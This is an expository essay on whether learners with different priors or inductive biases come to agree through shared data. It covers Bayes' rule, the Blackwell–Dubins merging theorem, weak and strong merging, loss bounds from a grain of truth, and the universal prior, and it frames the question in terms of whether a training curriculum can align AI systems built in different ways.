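# Can shared experience make learners with different inductive biases agree?

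## What does it mean for two learners to share experience and agree?

A learner is anything that turns past observations into predictions or choices, such as a doctor reading test results, a weather service, an ideal reasoner in a probability textbook or a neural network. Two learners can see exactly the same observations and still predict different things because they started from different assumptions about what those observations mean. Statisticians, philosophers and economists have long studied whether enough shared data removes such differences. It provably does under some conditions, and probability theorists call this the merging of opinions. There are also conditions under which the disagreement provably lasts, however much data they share.

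The usual way to make "different assumptions" exact is Bayesian. A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a probability before it sees any data, and these probabilities are its prior. When evidence E arrives, Bayes' rule turns the prior probability of a hypothesis H into a new one, the posterior:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(E | H), the likelihood, is how probable the evidence would be if H were true. The rule is easiest to use with odds. The posterior odds between two hypotheses are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of their likelihoods. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives the example of a condition that 1% of people have and a test that comes back positive for 95% of those people and 5% of everyone else. A positive result is 19 times as likely with the condition as without it, but the prior odds of having the condition are 1 to 99. The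 posterior odds are therefore 19 to 99, so a patient who tests positive probably doesn't have the condition.

*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes the standard view that rationality requires coherent probabilities and updating by Bayes' rule, but puts no further constraint on the prior. On this view, two reasoners can both be rational and still disagree because they started with different priors.

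### Why every learner needs a bias

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner favour one generalisation over others that fit the data equally well. A prior is its Bayesian form, but the term also covers the many learners that never compute with Bayes' rule.

Counting shows why every learner needs an inductive bias. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied functions that take seven binary digits and return a 0 or a 1. There are 128 possible inputs. After a learner has seen the right answers for 64 of them, each of the other 64 answers could still be 0 or 1, so 2^64 functions (about 2 × 10^19) fit everything it has seen. A learner that picks among these functions at random does no better than chance on the remaining inputs.

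A theorem by David Wolpert generalises the point. Every learner's accuracy on unseen cases is exactly 50% when averaged over all possible yes-or-no classification problems, as Goldblum and colleagues (2023) state it in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*. They also argue that real problems share a good deal of structure, which the right bias can exploit. That seems correct, and it makes the choice of bias matter more.

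Sterkenburg sets out a short argument, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that every learner has blind spots. Given any computable predictor of binary sequences, we can construct a sequence that it fails to predict. At each step, we compute the predictor's probabilities for the next digit and write down a digit to which it gave one half or less. The sequence follows a fixed, computable rule, yet the predictor never learns to predict it, while a different predictor with that rule built in would get every digit right.

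### Three learners and one coin

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. Three learners know only that the tosses are independent and that the coin has some fixed heads rate r between 0 and 1, so each holds a prior over r.

The Beta distributions are a convenient family of priors. Beta(a, b) gives the rate r a density proportional to r^(a−1) × (1−r)^(b−1). After h heads and t tails, Bayes' rule multiplies this by r^h × (1−r)^t, which gives Beta(a+h, b+t). The probability of heads on the next toss is then (a+h) / (a+b+h+t), so a and b act like counts of heads and tails seen before the first toss.

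Learner A starts from Beta(1,1), under which every rate of heads is equally probable. Learner B starts from Beta(1,99), which puts nearly all its weight close to zero, as if B had already seen one head in 100 tosses. Learner C spreads its weight evenly over rates from 0 to 0.5 and gives higher rates no weight. If exactly 70% of the tosses land heads, the learners assign the following probabilities to heads on the next toss.

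| Tosses seen | Heads | A | B | C | Gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 7 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.06 |

(The gaps are calculated from unrounded figures.) The first ten tosses drive A and B further apart, because A moves quickly and B hardly moves. So growing disagreement early on is poor evidence that two learners will never agree. It is also hard to tell early on which learner has the fatal flaw, because C's forecasts are closer to the truth than B's for about the first 240 tosses.

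The odds form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds by the strength of the evidence, shows why B comes to favour 0.7 and C does not. Compare just two rates, 0.7 and 0.1. B's prior favours 0.1 by a factor of 3^98, or about 6 × 10^46. Seven heads in ten tosses favour 0.7 by a factor of only about 30,500. At the same proportion of heads, a hundred tosses favour 0.7 by about 7 × 10^44, nearly enough to cancel the prior, and a thousand favour it by about 10^448. B's prior odds are fixed while the evidence grows exponentially with the number of tosses, so the evidence eventually outweighs the prior. C's prior odds for 0.7 are zero, and zero times any number is zero. Its posterior concentrates near 0.5, the closest rate it allows, and stays there.

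Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, distinguishes soft biases, which are preferences that data can override, from restriction biases, which remove hypotheses altogether. B has a soft bias and C has a restriction bias. Wilson illustrates the difference with curve fitting. A learner that can draw only straight lines has a restriction bias. A learner that can draw very wiggly curves, but incurs a penalty that rises with each higher power of x in its formula, has a soft bias. It draws a straight line through points that lie on a line, and bends the line when later points require it. Wilson recommends soft biases for building good predictors. The case for them is at least as strong when the goal is agreement, since a soft bias about one unknown number only means that the learners need more data to agree, though soft biases can cause more trouble in harder problems.

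### Measuring the gap

The last column of the table shows the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two learners assign to any one event. A single toss has only two outcomes, so the distance is the difference between their probabilities of heads.

The other standard measure starts from log loss, which charges a learner −ln(p) when something happens to which it gave probability p. Confident mistakes are expensive. If the very first toss is a head, A loses 0.69 and B loses 4.61. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the expected extra log loss from predicting with one distribution, Q, when the data come from another, P:

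KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes x. Measured against the real coin, B's extra loss is 2.62 per toss at the start and 0.009 after a thousand tosses. C's levels off at about 0.08 and never falls below that, so C goes on paying for its prior at every toss for ever.

Unlike total variation distance, KL divergence depends on which learner's probabilities are treated as true. Before any tosses, B's expected extra loss is 1.61 if A's probabilities are true, and A's is 0.64 if B's are true. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures*, cite Pinsker's inequality, by which the square of the total variation distance is at most half the KL divergence, so a small KL divergence guarantees that the two learners' probabilities are close.

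### Agreement about what?

After a thousand tosses, the probabilities A and B give for heads on the next toss differ by only 0.06, but the two learners still disagree about the long run. A gives about a 98% chance that the share of heads over all future tosses will settle above 0.67, while B gives about 1%. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event, and over events in the whole future it is still about 0.97. It falls to 0.06 only after around a million tosses.

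Mathematicians distinguish between weak and strong merging. Two learners merge weakly if their probabilities come together for the next few observations, and strongly if their probabilities come together for every future event at once. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962 guarantees that A and B eventually merge strongly, because neither prior rules out anything that the other allows.

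Sometimes two learners can merge only weakly. Suppose A watches the coin alongside an observer who knows that the heads rate is exactly 0.7. A's forecasts for the next toss converge on the observer's. But the observer gives probability 1 to the event that the long-run share of heads is exactly 0.7, while A gives it probability 0 after any number of tosses, because A spreads its belief over a continuum of rates and gives no single rate positive probability. The distance between their forecasts for the whole future therefore stays at 1. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) shows that A's forecasting formula, the Laplace rule, merges weakly with every possible coin, and notes that no learner can merge strongly with all of them. For most purposes this hardly matters, since no finite record of tosses could show whether that event is true.

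Two learners can make the same predictions and still disagree about what is worth doing. A learner's values are what its choices promote, whether described as goals, a utility function or a ranking of outcomes. If two learners start with A's prior and see the same thousand tosses, their predictions will be identical. But if one wants heads and the other wants tails, the first will refuse to exchange this coin for a fair one and the second will accept. More tosses will not resolve this disagreement. Data can settle a question only if different answers to it would produce different data, and the tosses provide evidence about the coin but not about which side to want.

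### Where a neural network keeps its prior

A neural network is a set of simple units joined by numerical weights, and training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the network's error on examples. Nobody writes down a prior for the network, but something must still select among the 2^64 functions that fit the examples. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) attributes this bias to the network's structure, its training algorithm and the handling of its training data.

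Mingard and colleagues measured part of a network's inductive bias. They set the network's weights at random, recorded which function of seven binary digits it computed before any training, and repeated this 10^8 times. How often each function turned up is a prior in the ordinary sense, and this prior heavily favoured simple functions. When they drew the weights from a wider distribution, the prior favoured simple functions less, and networks trained from such weights did worse on simple targets. Even then, they estimate, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times more probable than the average one. So a network's structure and the distribution of its initial weights together act as a prior, and the same structure can have quite different priors if that distribution changes.

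Initial weights can come from earlier training instead of being random, and the bias then includes the effects of that training. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, cite a network that learned new linguistic rules from 100 examples after earlier training had prepared its weights. The same structure with ordinary starting weights needed about 20,000. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, deliberately trained a chosen Bayesian prior into a network. They found that one type of network learned the prior much more readily than another, so structure still mattered.

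The comparison is weakest for the training rule, because a Bayesian learner reweights every hypothesis, while training adjusts a single set of weights to reduce error, then stops. Mingard and colleagues report that, to a first approximation, networks end up at each function as often as Bayes' rule would predict. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, think the strict version of that claim is probably false for real networks. One training method would satisfy it in principle but would take unrealistically long, and ordinary training departs from the Bayesian prediction at fine scales. They find it more plausible that training lands in a given low-error region about as often as random initial weights would. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, conclude that long training settles into a tempered (flattened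 or sharpened) version of the Bayesian posterior, adjusted for which solutions training can reach from its current weights.

If a network's structure permits a solution that training cannot reach, the network may behave like learner C even though its prior looks like learner B's. Theorems about exact Bayesian learners therefore suggest, but don't guarantee, what networks will do.

The practical worry for artificial intelligence is whether a system will be aligned, meaning that it has the values people intend it to have. A system's architecture is what is built in, including its structure, its learning rule and any innate reward signals. Its curriculum is the choice of training data and, where order matters, their sequence. Does alignment depend mainly on architecture, so that a mind built unlike ours would turn out unlike us even with the same upbringing? Or can a well-chosen curriculum ensure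 alignment across very different architectures?

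## When does shared data provably bring different priors to the same predictions?

A well-chosen curriculum can ensure alignment across very different architectures only if shared data can bring different learners to the same predictions. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem gives a condition under which this happens for learners that update exactly by Bayes' rule. The condition concerns only which events each learner treats as impossible, so learners that meet it eventually agree however far apart their other probabilities start.

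### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

Suppose that observations x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on arrive without end, and let P and Q be two probability distributions over the whole infinite sequence. Any Bayesian learner has such a distribution, which is the average of its hypotheses' predictions, weighted by its prior. After n observations, P and Q give an event A the probabilities P(A | x₁…xₙ) and Q(A | x₁…xₙ). The total variation distance between them is

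dₙ = sup_A | P(A | x₁…xₙ) − Q(A | x₁…xₙ) |

where "sup" picks out the largest gap over all events A, including events that no finite record could settle, such as "heads comes up infinitely often".

P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q if every event that Q gives probability zero also has probability zero under P. The usual notation is P ≪ Q. The theorem is then one line long:

If P ≪ Q, then dₙ → 0 as n → ∞, P-almost surely.

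"P-almost surely" means that the set of sequences along which the gap closes has probability 1 under P. The gap may never close along some other sequences, but the set of those sequences has probability zero under P.

The theorem requires Q to allow everything that P allows, but P may rule out things that Q allows. Merging then has probability 1 under P, but not necessarily under Q. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* points out that merging has probability 1 under both if each distribution is absolutely continuous with respect to the other.

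The coin learners from the last section show the difference. Learner A spreads its belief evenly over all heads rates, so it allows everything that learner C allows. C is therefore certain that the two will come to agree. A gives agreement only a 50% chance, because C rules out every rate above 0.5.

### Why the theorem holds

Consider an observer, P, who knows that a coin's heads rate is 0.7, and a learner, Q, who gives probability one half to that rate and one half to the coin being fair. The proof follows the ratio of the probabilities that they give to everything seen so far:

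Lₙ = Q(x₁…xₙ) / P(x₁…xₙ)

The ratio starts at 1. Q gives the first toss a 0.6 chance of heads and P gives it 0.7, so a head moves the ratio to 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86, and a tail moves it to 0.4/0.3, or about 1.33. By P's probabilities, the expected value after the toss is 0.7 × (0.6/0.7) + 0.3 × (0.4/0.3) = 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. The same cancellation happens at every step, for any P and Q that give every finite sequence some probability. The ratio is therefore a martingale under P, which means that its expected next value always equals its present value.

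Joseph Doob proved that a martingale that never falls below zero converges to a finite limit with probability 1. The ratio is like a share price in a fair market, where no trader can make endless profits while risking only a limited loss. If the price swung between a low and a high value forever, a trader could do that by repeatedly buying low and selling high. The loss would be limited because the price can't go below zero.

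The proof uses absolute continuity to show that this limit isn't zero. On sequences where the ratio falls to zero, Q's probability for the data becomes smaller than any fixed fraction of P's, so Q assigns probability zero to the set of those sequences. Since P ≪ Q, P must assign it probability zero too. In the example, the limit is one half, the prior weight Q assigned to the true rate.

The change in the ratio at each step is

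Lₙ₊₁ / Lₙ = Q(xₙ₊₁ | x₁…xₙ) / P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁…xₙ)

If a sequence of numbers converges to a positive limit, the ratio of each number to the one before it approaches 1. So the probabilities that P and Q give to each new observation get closer to each other, which is enough for weak merging.

Strong merging takes one more step. QuantEcon derives an exact formula for the gap in terms of the inverse ratio R = P/Q:

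dₙ = E_Q[ |R∞ − Rₙ| given x₁…xₙ ] / (2Rₙ)

Here E_Q is the average under Q, and R∞ is the value R finally settles at. The gap is therefore half the movement in R still expected under Q, divided by R's current value. That expected movement shrinks as R settles, unless a very unlikely but enormous jump keeps the average high. To rule this out, the proof caps R at a large number, shows that the expected movement below the cap goes to zero, and then raises the cap above R∞.

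In the example, the gap over the whole future is 0.5 before the first toss, 0.31 after ten tosses with seven heads, and 0.0003 after a hundred tosses with seventy heads.

### Certainty of agreement and actual agreement

*Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) describes two ways to read the theorem. P can be a second learner's opinion or the process that produces the data. These readings lead to quite different conclusions.

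When P and Q are both opinions, the theorem is about what the learners believe. If neither rules out anything that the other allows, each is certain that they will come to agree. Philosophers who hold that rationality leaves the choice of prior free have relied heavily on this result. Zaffora Blando's *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness* describes how they use such theorems to answer the charge that arbitrary priors make science subjective.

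But both learners can be wrongly certain that they will come to agree. Suppose learners D and E each believe that a coin's heads rate is either 0.3 or 0.7. D thinks these equally likely, while E favours 0.7 by 9 to 1. They give probability zero to exactly the same events, so each is certain that their predictions will merge. Now suppose the coin is fair. Each head multiplies both learners' odds for 0.7 by 7/3 and each tail multiplies them by 3/7, so both learners return to their priors whenever the numbers of heads and tails are equal. With a fair coin this happens infinitely often, with probability 1. Each time, D gives the next toss a 0.50 chance of heads and E gives it 0.66. They never settle into agreement, because both gave probability zero to a heads rate of 0.5.

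If P is the actual process, a learner whose distribution Q satisfies P ≪ Q will, with actual probability 1, end up with accurate forecasts of the whole future. Two such learners must also end up agreeing with each other, since the gap between their forecasts is at most the sum of their gaps from the truth. This is by far the stronger result, but its condition is hard to meet. QuantEcon explains that for independent tosses of a coin with an unknown rate, a learner meets it only by giving the exact true rate a positive prior probability, and that putting plenty of weight near the true rate is not enough.

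Learners A and B don't meet this condition for a coin with a rate of exactly 0.7. B starts out nearly sure that the rate is close to zero, but allows every rate. For them, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem guarantees only that each is certain they will agree. They do eventually agree, because by the Bernstein–von Mises theorem both posteriors approach the same bell curve around the observed share of heads. So two learners can merge with each other in the actual world even though neither merges strongly with the truth. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed in 1986 that this kind of agreement can fail in problems with infinitely many unknowns.

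### How much must the learners have in common?

Absolute continuity is one of several conditions that compare the probabilities two distributions assign to events. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* ranks these conditions by strength, and each condition in the table implies the one below it.

| Condition | What it requires | Merging of Q with P |
|---|---|---|
| Grain of truth | For some fixed c > 0, Q(x) ≥ c × P(x) for every finite sequence x | Strong |
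| Absolute continuity | If Q gives an event probability zero, so does P, for every event | Strong |
| Weak dominance | (1/n) × ln(Q(x₁…xₙ)/P(x₁…xₙ)) → 0, P-almost surely | Almost weak |
| Local absolute continuity | If Q gives a finite sequence probability zero, so does P | None guaranteed |

A grain of truth is the easiest of these conditions to meet. If a Bayesian learner has a list of hypotheses and gives the true one a prior weight of w, its probability for any sequence is at least w times the true probability, so w serves as the constant c. Any two learners whose lists both contain the truth therefore merge strongly with it and with each other. This holds even if their lists differ in every other way and one gives the truth a weight of one half while the other gives it one in a billion. This is the best case for the view that shared experience removes differences in inductive bias.

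Absolute continuity is a slightly weaker condition than a grain of truth. Suppose a coin has a heads rate of 2/3 until its first tail and is fair from then on, while a learner assumes that it is fair throughout. The learner's probability for an opening run of n heads is (3/4)ⁿ times the true probability. No positive constant c is below (3/4)ⁿ for every n, so the learner has no grain of truth. But the coin is certain to land tails eventually, and from then on the learner's forecasts are correct.

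Strong merging requires absolute continuity. Kalai and Lehrer (1992) studied several senses of merging to learn when players in infinite games and traders in changing economies reach equilibrium. In the version published in 1994, they proved the converse of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem: if Q merges strongly with P, then P ≪ Q. (This assumes that Q gives positive probability to every finite sequence that could occur, so that the learners can update on whatever they see.) Suppose that some event has positive probability under P and zero under Q. Its probability under Q stays at zero whatever the evidence. But if the event is going to happen, its probability under P rises towards 1 as data accumulate, so the gap between the two approaches 1 instead of 0.

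Under weak dominance, the ratio of the learner's probability for the data to the true probability can shrink toward zero, as long as it doesn't shrink exponentially fast. Lehrer and Smorodinsky, in *Compatible Measures and Merging*, introduced almost weak merging to describe the result. The gap in short-run forecasts goes to zero on average over time, but it can still be large on rare occasions. Suppose a coin always lands heads, and a learner forecasts heads with certainty except on tosses 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, when it forecasts heads with 50% probability. In the first million tosses it makes 20 of these weaker forecasts, and its average error is 0.00001. But they never stop, so the learner doesn't merge even weakly. For most practical purposes it would be as good as a learner that merges, unless the rare errors fell on the tosses that mattered most.

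Weak merging lies between strong and almost weak merging, and Kalai and Lehrer found a sufficient condition for it that is nearly necessary. If the successive ratios Lₙ₊₁/Lₙ tend to 1 P-almost surely, Q merges weakly with P. Conversely, if Q merges weakly with P, the ratios tend to 1 in probability, meaning that the probability of their differing from 1 by more than any fixed amount tends to 0.

### Agreeing on what is possible so far

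The weakest condition, local absolute continuity, does not guarantee merging. It requires only that the learner never see a finite record that it considered impossible. Suppose one learner is certain that a coin's heads rate is 1/3 and another is certain that it is 2/3. Both give every sequence of n tosses a probability of at least 1/3ⁿ, so no finite record can rule out either view. Yet their probabilities for heads on the next toss will always differ by 1/3. For some events about the infinite future, their probabilities differ by 1, the largest possible gap. For example, the first learner gives probability 1 to the long-run share of heads being at most one half, and the second gives it probability 0. Zaffora Blando calls this outcome polarisation. It occurs whenever two learners consider the same finite records possible but one gives probability 1, and the other probability 0, to some event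 about the infinite future.

Learners can agree on the best guess without their probabilities merging. If one learner is certain that a coin's heads rate is 1/3 and another is certain that it is 1/4, both will bet on tails at every toss. Someone who saw only their bets would think they agreed completely, but their probabilities never get any closer.

Two learners can fail to merge strongly even if their disagreement about each new measurement shrinks towards zero. QuantEcon works through a case with measurements that follow a bell curve of standard deviation 1. One learner expects every measurement to average 0, and the other expects the mth measurement to average 2/√m. By the ten-thousandth measurement, their expectations are only 0.02 apart and the gap between their forecasts for that measurement is less than 0.01. But the gap between their forecasts for the whole future is still exactly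 1, and it stays there. They would merge strongly if the second learner expected 2/m instead. By a 1948 theorem of Shizuo Kakutani, strong merging here depends on whether the squares of the differences between their expectations add up to a finite total, which they do for 2/m but not for 2/√m. If the total is infinite, an endless record would contain enough evidence to tell the two opinions apart with certainty, even though each new measurement contributes almost none.

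### One learner for every coin

Learner A, whose forecasts follow Laplace's rule, merges weakly with every coin but strongly with none. The reason lies in the likelihood ratio, which is A's probability for the full record divided by the true probability. If the true rate is 0.7 and exactly 70% of the tosses land heads, the ratio is about 0.11 after 100 tosses and about 0.011 after 10,000. It shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so its limit is zero and absolute continuity fails. A still merges weakly because weak merging requires only that each new toss leave the ratio almost unchanged, and the ratio shrinks slowly enough to meet that condition.

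No learner can merge strongly with every coin. To merge strongly with a coin whose rate is r, a learner must give positive probability to the event that the long-run share of heads is exactly r. At most one of these events can happen, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. At most one of them can have a probability above 1/2, at most two above 1/3, and so on, so the rates with positive probability can be arranged in a list. No list, even an infinite one, contains every rate between 0 and 1. For example, a learner that divides all its weight among the rates that are ratios of whole numbers, giving some to each, would merge strongly with a coin whose rate is 7/10 but not with one whose rate is 1/√2.

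The restriction to lists loses no generality for strong merging. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* reports a theorem of Daniil Ryabko's about any class of processes, however large. If some forecaster merges strongly with every process in the class, then so does a Bayesian mixture over a countable part of the class, meaning a part whose members can be listed. Replacing Bayes' rule with another forecasting method therefore gains nothing for strong merging. The theorem doesn't show how to find the right list, which would be most of the difficulty in practice.

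A learner can also predict with a single hypothesis instead of averaging over its list. Under the minimum description length principle, it selects the hypothesis that minimises −log P(x) plus a penalty for the hypothesis's complexity. The same thesis reports a proof by Marcus Hutter that such a learner merges strongly with the truth if the truth is on its countable list, even though its selected hypothesis may never stop changing. This is mildly encouraging for neural networks, since training also yields one solution instead of a weighted average of many. But the proof assumes that the learner always finds the hypothesis with the best score, and we can't assume that training does.

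### An axiom that the theorem needs

The Blackwell–Dubins proof relies on countable additivity, the axiom that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Leonard Savage's axioms for rational preference require this only for finite lists. Pomatto and colleagues show that without countable additivity, two rational learners can have compatible opinions and still disagree forever.

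In their example, one learner is sure that a coin is fair. The other thinks there is a 50% chance that it is always fair and a 50% chance that it is fair until some unknown toss and lands tails every time after that. This second learner gives each particular toss probability zero of being the point of change. Under countable additivity, the chance of any change would then be zero as well, so the example needs probabilities that are not countably additive. However many tosses the learners have seen, any change would still almost certainly lie in the future, so the data are never evidence for or against it. The second learner therefore always gives probability 1/2 to heads coming up infinitely often, while the first gives it probability 1.

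Their forecasts for any finite number of tosses are identical from the start, so this failure affects only strong merging and gives little reason to worry about two real learners. But it does show that agreement about every finite run of tosses implies agreement about everything only under an assumption about infinity that one can reasonably reject.

Pomatto and colleagues also connect merging to the testing of experts. Suppose a tester wants a test that an informed, honest expert can expect to pass. If experts may announce any opinion that Savage's axioms allow, an ignorant expert can pass any such test with high probability, whatever the data, by choosing at random which opinion to announce. When experts are limited to opinions that merge with every compatible opinion, there is a test that ignorant experts cannot cheat this way.

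### Betting against forecasters who disagree

Vovk (2023), in *Convergence of opinions*, replaces absolute continuity with a betting game. He points out that the original theorem doesn't apply if each of two forecasters gives probability one in a million to an event that the other considers impossible, even if they agree about everything else. In the game, two forecasters announce probabilities for the whole future at every step, and a sceptic bets against each of them separately at the odds implied by those probabilities. The sceptic starts with one unit of money against each forecaster and has a strategy which guarantees that, on every possible sequence, either the gap between their forecasts goes to zero or the sceptic's money in at least one of the games grows without limit.

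The forecasters who are certain of heads rates of 2/3 and 1/3 illustrate the strategy. Against the 2/3 forecaster, the sceptic makes a bet that multiplies the stake by 3/4 on heads and by 3/2 on tails, which is fair by that forecaster's probabilities. Against the 1/3 forecaster, the sceptic makes the opposite bet, which multiplies the stake by 3/2 on heads and by 3/4 on tails. Whichever way the coin lands, the product of the two fortunes grows by a factor of 3/2 × 3/4 = 9/8. If each fortune starts at 1, the product is about 130,000 after 100 tosses, so at least one fortune must be 361 or more. The sceptic doesn't need to know anything about the coin, because the product grows as long as the forecasters disagree.

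This guarantee is more useful than "almost surely" for anyone who has a single record and doesn't know which process produced it. If two forecasters go on disagreeing, the record will eventually discredit at least one of them, and possibly both. But nothing in the game makes a discredited forecaster change its predictions. Vovk considers it a big disadvantage that his theorem, like the original, describes only the limit and doesn't bound how long agreement takes.

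### Which sequences bring agreement?

A result that holds "almost surely" does not specify which sequences lead to agreement. Work on algorithmic randomness identifies them for learners whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Roughly, a sequence is random for a probability distribution P if it passes every statistical test that a program can specify and that P-almost every sequence passes. For example, a sequence that is random for a fair coin must have a long-run share of heads of exactly one half. The sequences that are random for a learner's distribution therefore represent its assumptions about the world's long-run patterns.

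Zaffora Blando proves that if every sequence that is random for P is also random for Q, then Q merges strongly with P. This holds for all the main definitions of randomness except one very weak one. The learners who are certain of heads rates of 1/3 and 2/3 have no random sequences in common, because no sequence can have both long-run shares of heads. On this account, learners come to agree if they already share enough assumptions about the general regularities in the data, even if they start out disagreeing about every particular forecast.

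Huttegger and colleagues show that a form of weak merging corresponds exactly to a kind of randomness. They consider every computable Q whose total expected extra log loss over the infinite sequence is finite when P is true. This condition is stronger than absolute continuity. Along a single sequence, they add up the KL divergences between P's and Q's forecasts for each next observation. The sum is finite for every such Q exactly when the sequence is random for P under Martin-Löf's definition, the best-known one. A finite sum means that the divergences go to zero, so the forecasts converge. If the sequence isn't random for P, the sum is infinite for at least one such Q.

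## How much data does agreement take?

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem puts no limit on how long two learners can take to agree. A stronger condition, called a grain of truth, limits how much a Bayesian learner can lose in total through a bad prior. It requires the learner to give the true process a positive prior weight w. The expected KL divergence of the learner's predictions from that process, summed over all time, is then at most ln(1/w). This bound doesn't determine when the losses occur.

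### Deriving the bound

Call the true process μ and the learner's weighted average over its hypotheses ξ. A prior weight of w on μ gives the learner a grain of truth of that size:

ξ(x₁…xₙ) ≥ w × μ(x₁…xₙ)

Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

ln( μ(x₁…xₙ) / ξ(x₁…xₙ) ) ≤ ln(1/w)

The left-hand side is how much more log loss the learner incurs over n observations than a forecaster who used μ from the start. Sterkenburg shows that the inequality holds for every sequence and every hypothesis μ in the mixture, whether or not μ is true.

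If μ is true, averaging over the records it could produce turns the left-hand side into a KL divergence. The probability of a record is the product of the probabilities of its successive observations, so the divergence splits into one term for each step:

E[KL₁] + E[KL₂] + … + E[KLₙ] ≤ ln(1/w)

Here KLₜ is the divergence between the true forecast and the learner's forecast for observation t, given all earlier observations. The right-hand side doesn't depend on n, so the bound holds even over infinitely many observations.

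Suppose w is 2^−100, or about one in 10^30. The total is then at most 100 × ln 2 = 69.3 nats, the unit of log loss when the logarithms are natural, so the expected divergence can exceed 0.01 at no more than about 6,930 steps. If the true process is a fixed binary sequence, the learner's best guess is wrong at most 100 times. Each time it is wrong, the learner gave the actual digit a probability of at most one half, so the probability it gives the whole record falls by at least half. That probability can never fall below 2^−100.

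Similar limits hold with high probability, not just on average. In *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, Hutter and Muchnik (2007) proved a version for the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of the gap between two forecasts. With w = 2^−100, the chance that this distance reaches 0.01 on more than about 8,930 steps is below 1 in 20,000.

The bound also limits disagreement between learners. Suppose one learner gives the truth a prior weight of one half and another gives it one in a billion. Their total expected divergences from the truth are at most 0.69 and 20.7 nats. Whenever their probabilities for some outcome of the next observation differ by more than 0.1, at least one of them differs from the true probability by more than 0.05, so by Pinsker's inequality that learner's divergence at that step is more than 0.005 nats. The expected number of such steps is therefore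 at most about 4,280. The second learner's prior weight on the truth is half a billion times smaller than the first's, but its bound is only 20 nats higher because the bound grows with the logarithm of 1/w.

### A million steps of agreement

Two learners, F and G, consider two hypotheses about a binary sequence. On the "constant" hypothesis, every digit is 0. On the "switch" hypothesis, the first million digits are 0 and all later digits are 1. F gives "constant" a prior probability of 99% and "switch" 1%, while G reverses these probabilities.

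If the first million digits are all 0, both learners predict each of them with certainty. The two hypotheses give each of these digits the same probability, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them unchanged. For digit 1,000,001, F then gives 0 a probability of 0.99, while G gives it 0.01.

If that digit is a 1, F loses ln(100), or 4.6 nats, the most the bound allows in total, after losing nothing for a million steps. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) shows that after any record, the expected future loss is at most the logarithm of one over the truth's current posterior weight. For F that weight is still 0.01 after a million digits, so a million perfect forecasts have not reduced how much it might still lose.

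Here a single digit ends the disagreement, but it can last longer when the data are noisy. Suppose a coin is fair for a million tosses and then has a heads rate of either 0.6 or 0.4. If F gives 0.6 a probability of 99% and G gives it 1%, their forecasts for the first toss after the change differ by about 0.2. If the true rate is 0.6, G needs around 57 tosses after the change, on average, to consider the two rates equally likely.

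There can also be many switches. A rule could have 100 unknown binary digits, each of which affects the sequence only once, at a time fixed in advance. A learner that considers all 2^100 versions equally probable will give each value of the digit a probability of one half at each of those times. Its log loss is 0.69 nats each time and 69.3 nats in total, however far apart the times are.

A long record of agreement is weak evidence about the future if the remaining hypotheses have made the same predictions so far. The value of the data depends on how well they distinguish between those hypotheses. If the switch depended on the situation instead of the date, a teacher who knew which situation would make the predictions differ could show it first, while a teacher who didn't know might provide a million examples that didn't help.

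### A prior over every program

The bound makes it attractive to give some weight to every process that could possibly be true. Ray Solomonoff proposed a way of doing this in the 1960s, and Leonid Levin later made it mathematically rigorous. Take a universal computer, meaning one that can imitate any other, and feed it random bits as its program. The universal prior of a record x is the probability that the computer's output begins with x:

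M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

The sum runs over the shortest inputs p that make the output begin with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. (Some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible next digits can add up to less than 1. Rescaling them corrects this.)

This prior is also a Bayesian mixture. A process whose shortest program has K bits gets a weight of roughly 2^−K, so a 100-bit process has a total penalty of roughly 69 nats. Because shorter programs get more weight, many people regard the universal prior as a formal version of Occam's razor.

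But program length depends on the computer, called the reference machine. Suppose machine U can run programs written for machine V after reading a translator of c bits. Every program for V then has a version for U that is at most c bits longer, so U's prior gives every record at least 2^−c times the probability that V's prior gives it. On any record, a learner that uses U loses at most c × ln 2 nats more than one that uses V. Both learners give every computable process some weight, so they eventually agree on data from any such process.

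The number c is fixed for any two given machines, but for a given record we can choose a machine that makes c as large as we like. We could design one that runs ordinary programs only after it has read a million 1s, and reserves its shorter codes for rules we want it to favour. The machine is still universal, but the bound on the extra loss is about 693,000 nats. Sterkenburg writes that the ratio between the probabilities that two universal priors give the same record can be "literally anything".

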